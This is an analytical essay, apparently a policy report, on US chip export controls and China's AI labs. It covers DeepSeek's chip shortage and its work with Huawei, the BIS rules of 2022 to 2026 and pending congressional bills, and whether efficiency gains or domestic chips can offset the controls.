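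### Liang on chips and money

When 36Kr asked Liang about fundraising, he said that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money and that its problem was chip bans, not money. In the same interview, he said that more investment doesn't mean more innovation, or big companies would already have a monopoly on it. He thought Chinese companies lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people.

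By 2026, according to minutes that Zhang Yushuo describes, he attributed all the differences with the United States in talent, models and applications to computing resources. The minutes put DeepSeek's stock at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. If that is right, DeepSeek had been working with far fewer chips than the 50,000 Hoppers SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025.

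Liang also reportedly said that the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even with all of its new funding, about $7.4 billion. Training one on the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for V4-Pro would take 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 128 million H800 chip-hours at V3's speed. Even at the $4.50 an hour that Google agreed to pay SpaceX for each H100e, that final run would cost less than $600 million, but it would occupy 20,000 H800s for almost nine months. For a single run, chips were a tighter limit than money, though experiments and serving users could easily use up the rest of the budget.

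Liang's complaints count against the idea that the controls helped DeepSeek overall. The software claim could still be true, because a shortage can make a lab more efficient while leaving it worse off.

### DeepSeek's work with Huawei

DeepSeek's shift towards Chinese hardware is easier to document. Most AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so moving to another company's chips means rewriting a lot of code. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek announced that it had developed open-source programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei's support, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). The tools use TileLang, a language that lets engineers write simpler code and still get close to a chip's full speed. The two companies also worked on a system that connects 128 Ascend 950s.

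DeepSeek may also be helping to shape Huawei's future chips, according to two unnamed people cited in The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips*, a second-hand summary of that report, adds that Huawei engineers had been working in DeepSeek's offices and that DeepSeek planned to start training on the Ascend 950DT by the end of 2026. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang had told investors that using more domestic chips for training was a major priority.

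So far, DeepSeek has publicly shown only inference. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that at the start of December DeepSeek released the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend 950s. During two hours of live traffic, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. Users would find that fast, but the system had already processed and stored most of the input, and the figures don't show how many chips were used. The software also runs on Nvidia's Blackwells, and EconoTimes says DeepSeek is still looking for ways to get Nvidia's advanced chips.

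Other companies are hedging in the same way. Wu and colleagues found ByteDance advertising for one engineer to speed up inference on Nvidia chips and another who knew Ascend and Cambricon chips. Z.ai boasted in an advertisement that it had trained an image model entirely on domestic chips, but that model had only 16 billion parameters. The company's largest model probably has 10 to 100 times as many.

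According to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), November's limits on renting chips abroad are likely to turn domestic chips from a back-up plan into a priority. An analyst quoted there put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 55% in 2025, so a lot of spending could still move to domestic chips. The obstacle is supply, because SMIC, China's top chipmaker, was already running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. US controls also make it harder to add supply, since they cover chipmaking equipment as well as chips (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

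### Would Beijing have done this anyway?

The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018.

Beijing has also kept out Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to export. Besides restricting the H20 in 2025, it withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Kok and colleagues. The shipment amounts to about 600,000 H100e, more than ChinaTalk's count of all China's legal imports up to April 2026.

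Chinese companies, however, have tried hard to use Nvidia's chips, including by renting them abroad and buying smuggled ones. Without the controls, Beijing would have had to make its most successful companies give up better chips that they could buy freely. The controls partly spared it from doing so by limiting what those companies could buy. The controls also gave Beijing a reason to distrust any American supply, so even its refusal of the H200s may partly be a response to them. Most likely they sped up a shift that Beijing was already trying to bring about, but it is hard to say by how much, because there is no Chinese chip industry without controls to compare with.

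### How much scarcity can explain

The cost comparison between V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a rough upper limit on how much scarcity improved DeepSeek's software. On the assumptions most favourable to DeepSeek, V3 cost a fifth of what the trend predicted, so scarcity can explain at most about a fivefold saving, and High-Flyer's engineering, talented staff and lessons from other labs' models must account for some of that. A factor of two would be a generous guess for scarcity's share, and it would make up for only a small part of a tenfold shortage of chips.

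Comparing DeepSeek with OpenAI can't isolate the effect of the controls, because the two also differ in money and staff. A better comparison would be between Chinese labs and labs with similar budgets that can buy any chip, such as Mistral in France. If both groups published their models' active parameters and training token counts, researchers could measure how quickly each group's models improved at a fixed amount of training compute before and after the H800 ban of October 2023.

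The new limits on foreign rentals provide another test. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues expects Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, and Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in domestic data centres. If a shortage makes labs more efficient, Moonshot's and MiniMax's models should improve more than Alibaba's in 2027 at the same training compute, after allowing for differences in distillation.

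## What do chip export controls assume, and which assumptions hold?

The United States controls chip exports through licences. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists products that nobody may ship to certain countries or buyers without one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the long-run aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the compute they need to develop and run frontier models.

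That plan works only if frontier models need very large amounts of compute and the controls cut how much Chinese labs can use. Chinese labs must also be unable to make up the loss with better methods or Chinese chips, and the delay must be worth the controls' downsides.

### The rules since October 2022

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling, which is how DeepSeek got its H800s. The October 2023 rule kept the licence requirement for the whole of China and closed loopholes like this one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to deliver advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in any other country, which BIS restated in May 2026 (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement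 Pause Has Limits*). But a Malaysian company could still buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese company.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to license exports of advanced chips to any country. The rule also covered the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

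Policy on individual chips then changed several times. The government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic speed. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also lists a 25% tariff. Nvidia later stopped shipping H200s to China although it had received some licences, according to Kok and colleagues.

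The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Exporters now need a licence if they know a chip will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is American. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also formally scraps most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

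BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 758 H100s. The table shows how long 758 H100s, running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, would take to train three Chinese models.

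| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| Kimi K3 (Tech Buzz China's estimate) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 years |

The threshold is therefore low enough that a competitive training run at one site would need a licence. It limits other uses less. The rule adds up the chips in data centres that work together as one system, but as Morrison Foerster describe it, a lab could rent just under the limit at each of several unconnected sites. The lab could use those sites to serve users or run small experiments, though not to pretrain a large model.

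### The bills before Congress

BIS can relax its own rules, as it did for the H200, and some members of Congress want to remove that discretion. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The January relaxation did not cover chips that powerful, so the act would mainly stop the administration from extending it to them.

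Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The defence bill text released on 8 December contains three chip measures, and the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld say the measures gained momentum from revelations about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the company at the centre of one of the largest alleged smuggling cases. Tiahrt argued for leaving such measures out to avoid harming the American chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

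The House had already passed a separate bill on renting, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl. The November rule covers rentals only by controlling the chips. Under the rule, a data centre that is already serving Chinese customers and ignores the deadline will "face future export restrictions", a threat that matters less to an operator that isn't planning to buy more chips. Morrison Foerster also call BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, and a law that covered renting directly would leave less room for that argument.

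### Do frontier models need very large compute?

The most direct evidence is the MIT regression by Mertens and colleagues, which finds that compute explains 80 to 90% of frontier performance. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the share falls to about half when the slope for larger models is used, and the data end before reasoning models became dominant.

The case is stronger for a lab's whole stock of chips than for any single training run. Labs with large and small budgets use most of their research compute for experiments, and OpenAI's researchers now use AI agents that need additional chips to run. But this only shows how labs choose to use the chips they have, and nobody knows how few they could manage with.

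Amodei based his case for the controls on this assumption. In January 2025 he predicted that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, and that if China couldn't get them, the United States and its allies would have a commanding lead, at least for a time. His number looks about right for the leading American labs. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, and fleets have been growing three- or fourfold a year. But China also has millions of H100e, if ChinaTalk's count is close, though no single Chinese lab seems to have anything like that many. Amodei's argument therefore depends on China's compute staying scattered among many companies and sites, which the controls make more likely but can't guarantee.

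### Do the controls reduce what Chinese labs can use?

Export controls have clearly limited DeepSeek's compute. The company blamed policy constraints for filling only an eighth of the network it had designed. The effect on China as a whole is harder to see. In ChinaTalk's count for April 2026, smuggled and rented chips made up 52% of China's compute. The smuggled chips got through because the ban on them was poorly enforced, and the rented ones because the rules allowed renting until November.

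Beijing is also limiting the supply. It held up a shipment of about 600,000 H200s that Washington was apparently prepared to allow. Those chips would have raised ChinaTalk's total by about a fifth, so US controls don't account for the whole Chinese shortage.

The November rule has had quicker effects than any earlier control. Kok and colleagues report that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the next generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for building data centres. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to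 four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they couldn't deliver servers already on order.

The shipments and the loan are better evidence than the statements because companies have already made them. Lau and Wu were forecasting the effects of a rule that was a few days old, and existing rentals can continue until February. Unnamed people said Moonshot expected its release interval to double, but only if it lost all its foreign compute. BIS could still grant licences, and some rentals will fall below the threshold.

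The rule can't explain much of the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, because the company had planned to release it in November and the rule only took effect on the 19th. One of the people who described the delay to The Business Times partly blamed American labs' defences against distillation, but said the limits on renting could now push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and which it says matches models three or four times as large. If that is accurate, a lab short of compute still released a competitive model.

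Chips are also still smuggled within Asia, but Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of diverted chips is re-export from the United States. They add that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Their firm sells the supply-chain data behind these claims, and the public part of the analysis doesn't show how large the American route is. If they are right, a rule aimed at Malaysia and its neighbours will miss much of the leakage.

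So the controls reduce Chinese compute, but before November they reduced it much less than the text of the rules suggests. The first good test of the new rule will come after February, when unlicensed rentals above the threshold should have stopped.

### Can efficiency make up the loss?

Chinese labs have stayed roughly four to eight months behind with far fewer chips, so efficiency has made up for much of the shortage. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described the pressure this was putting on American policy by July. In late November, AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) still described Chinese labs as "creeping ever closer" to their rivals.

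Catching up with last year's models is much easier than overtaking this year's, because the leading labs can use most of the same methods on more chips. Distillation is the exception. The recent crackdown on it matters because some of what looks like Chinese efficiency depended on access to American models, and the labs selling that access can withdraw it.

Without China's foreign rentals, ChinaTalk's total for the country falls from 2.8 million H100e to 1.8 million. By a rough calculation, better methods would make up for that loss in about five months if training efficiency triples each year, or in about two months at the 16-fold annual rate for matching existing models. These are national averages. A lab like Moonshot, which seems to rely heavily on chips abroad, would lose much more than a third of its compute, while Baidu might lose very little.

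The calculation also treats the loss as a one-time cut. IFP had expected China's rented compute to grow from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100e during 2027, and if the rule works, Chinese labs will lose that growth too. Efficiency gains can make up for a single cut fairly quickly, but they aren't enough for labs to keep up with a rival whose compute is multiplying every year and whose methods are improving just as fast.

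RAND analysts Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim responded more broadly to the claim that scarcity helps. They argued that if having less compute led to better innovation, startups with few chips would lead the field, but the leaders are companies that have spent more than $500 million on chips. This is a good argument against the view that Chinese labs are better off under the controls. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that scarcity makes a lab use each chip more carefully, because a careful lab can still lose to a wasteful one that has many more chips.

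### Was DeepSeek's success evidence for either side?

Brookings treated V3 as a stark illustration of why the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. RAND's analysts drew almost the opposite lesson, that V3 tested the controls before they had started to work. DeepSeek's parent company bought its 10,000 A100s before there were any controls, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which the October 2022 rule allowed by mistake. RAND's analysts say the Commerce Department realized the mistake within a month but didn't fix it until October 2023.

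DeepSeek's V3 doesn't show that working controls fail, or that they would have stopped DeepSeek. RAND's analysts say that if the government had written the rule properly the first time, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing performance than H100s. At the same utilization, pretraining V3 on 2,048 chips would then have taken about a year instead of 54 days. But DeepSeek could have kept to 54 days by using about 13,700 H20s, less than 1% of the 1.5 million that Chinese companies went on to buy. It could still have trained V3, though it would have needed more money, electricity and networking, and might have finished later.

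The timing also weakens Brookings's argument, because DeepSeek probably began work on V3's mixture-of-experts design, which saved the most compute, before the H800 ban. The design may still have been a response to the general difficulty of getting chips since 2022.

RAND's analysts also said that export controls need time to take effect. Nearly two years have passed since then, so DeepSeek's newer models should be a better test. US government testers put V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026, close to the seven-month average for Chinese models from 2023 to 2025. More than two years after the H800 ban, the lag had changed little. Supporters of the controls can rightly say that the H20, smuggling and rentals kept Chinese labs supplied throughout, but that also means the controls as enforced weren't achieving their purpose.

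V3 shows convincingly that in late 2024 a lab could come close to the frontier with a final run on 2,048 slightly weakened chips. This is strong evidence of how hard it is to keep a particular ability away from a determined lab, but it is little help in predicting who will lead the field.

### Will Chinese chips fill the gap?

This assumption is the best supported, at least for the next two years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei would have to make about three times its estimated 2026 output to maintain its existing production and also replace the growth in rentals that IFP had forecast for 2027. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues said Chinese chipmakers would have "a huge gap to fill" if Nvidia stopped supplying China altogether.

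Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows that Chinese chips can pretrain a large model, so the obstacle is how many chips there are and how fast they run. The supply depends on more than Huawei's skill, because two lapses gave the company a head start, according to RAND's analysts. First, TSMC made at least hundreds of thousands of AI processors that ended up with Huawei in violation of the controls. Second, reports of a coming U.S. ban on exports of high-bandwidth memory appeared in July 2024, but the ban came only in December, so Chinese companies had five months to stockpile the memory. Much of Huawei's recent production has depended on those parts.

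A forecast that Huawei will stay small therefore depends on enforcement. It assumes that memory and processors won't leak again and that China can't get enough chipmaking equipment to expand quickly. The United States is considering further limits on both equipment and AI memory, according to a Bloomberg report cited by AFP. Estimates of Huawei's current output already differ by more than a factor of two, so projections to 2028 deserve little confidence and can't be used to predict the 2030s.

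### Keeping a lead and keeping an ability out of reach

Supporters of the controls often conflate two aims. One is to keep American labs ahead of Chinese ones. The other is to stop Chinese labs, or anyone else, from getting a particular dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software. Falling compute requirements undermine the second aim far more than the first.

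Suppose an American lab uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train the first model with some dangerous ability, while the controls limit a Chinese lab to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Both labs' training methods become three times as efficient each year, and the American lab's training runs keep growing fivefold a year. After 2.1 years, the Chinese lab can train a model with the same ability using 10²⁵ FLOP. By then, the American lab's runs use 290 times as much compute as the Chinese lab's, up from ten times at the start. The controls have widened the American lead in compute without keeping the ability out of the Chinese lab's reach.

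The American lab keeps its lead because better methods help both labs, but the compute needed for the dangerous ability keeps falling for everyone. If it falls 16-fold a year, the rate for matching existing models, the Chinese lab reaches that ability in only ten months, when the American lab still has a 38-fold lead.

The AI Diffusion Rule had the same weakness. Its control on model weights applied above a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained just under that threshold in 2026 would have been about as capable as one trained with three times as many operations a year earlier. A government that wanted to control a fixed level of ability would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the rule would soon cover models trained by universities.

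Models that anyone can download make the second aim even harder to achieve. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes when stored at half a byte each. That fits in the memory of 18 H100s, which fit in three ordinary servers. Someone who downloads the model can run a copy without training anything, and no plausible chip control would keep three servers from a government or a well-funded criminal group.

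Chip controls can still limit how many copies of a model someone can run. RAND's analysts make this argument about reasoning models, which perform better when they use more compute to answer, and it applies even more to agents. A country with few chips might have a model that can attack software but be unable to run a hundred thousand copies of it at once. This is a good reason to control chips that are strong at inference, such as the H20. Controlling them helps both aims a little, but doesn't help much against abilities that are dangerous in a single copy.

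Faster efficiency gains also weaken the lead, because they shorten the follower's lag. But the leader benefits from each improvement too, whereas the compute needed to reach a fixed ability only falls. For the second aim, keeping such an ability out of reach, the controls can at most give time to prepare defences, probably between a few months and two years at current rates.

### Is the delay worth its cost?

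Evidence about chips can't settle this, because the answer depends on how much a month of lead is worth. If the November rule adds two months to the lag, as Ahmed's upper figure of nine months would imply, most people would see that as a small gain from a policy that has disrupted a large industry and several friendly countries. Supporters answer that each month is becoming more valuable. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and at that pace a six-month lead equals more than eleven months of progress at the old rate. Amodei hopes that a temporary lead at the right moment could become a lasting one as AI systems help to build their successors. That is possible, but it depends on how the next few years go, and nothing in the record of chip exports so far confirms it.

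The costs of export controls are hard to quantify. According to Kok and colleagues, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, used to argue more loudly than almost anyone in Washington for selling chips to China. The best commercial argument for selling is that Chinese companies that buy from Nvidia keep writing their software for its chips and don't fund Huawei's next one. Nvidia still had 55% of the Chinese market in 2025, so it has a lot of business left to lose. Brookings added that broad controls cost American companies sales around the world while doing little for American leadership, and that it was better to invest at home and "outrun the competition".

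Supporters have a reasonable reply to the first argument while Chinese supply is so tight. Huawei can't make enough chips for its existing customers, so an Nvidia sale today mostly adds to China's compute and takes little business from Huawei. The reply gets weaker as Chinese production grows. As for outrunning the competition, the United States has been investing at home and restricting exports at the same time. The two policies even reinforce each other slightly. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting a B300 had fallen 7% from $7.72 an hour at the end of October. Compute that Chinese labs lose in Malaysia may go to their American rivals, though the price could have fallen for other reasons.

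Organizations on both sides of this argument have a stake in it. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and Anthropic competes with the labs that would buy them. Brookings discloses that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors. BIS says it wants the world to adopt American technology, yet it has just made American chips harder to buy in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies there now have a reason to consider buying from Huawei once it has chips to spare.

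The January 2026 policy tried to get some of the benefits of both approaches by selling China older chips while holding back the newest. The H200s that Beijing kept out would have given China a fifth more compute, which is worth about two months of efficiency gains if efficiency triples each year. Two months may be too much to give China if the next two years decide who controls the most powerful AI systems, but if the competition lasts decades, Nvidia's place in the Chinese market could easily matter more.
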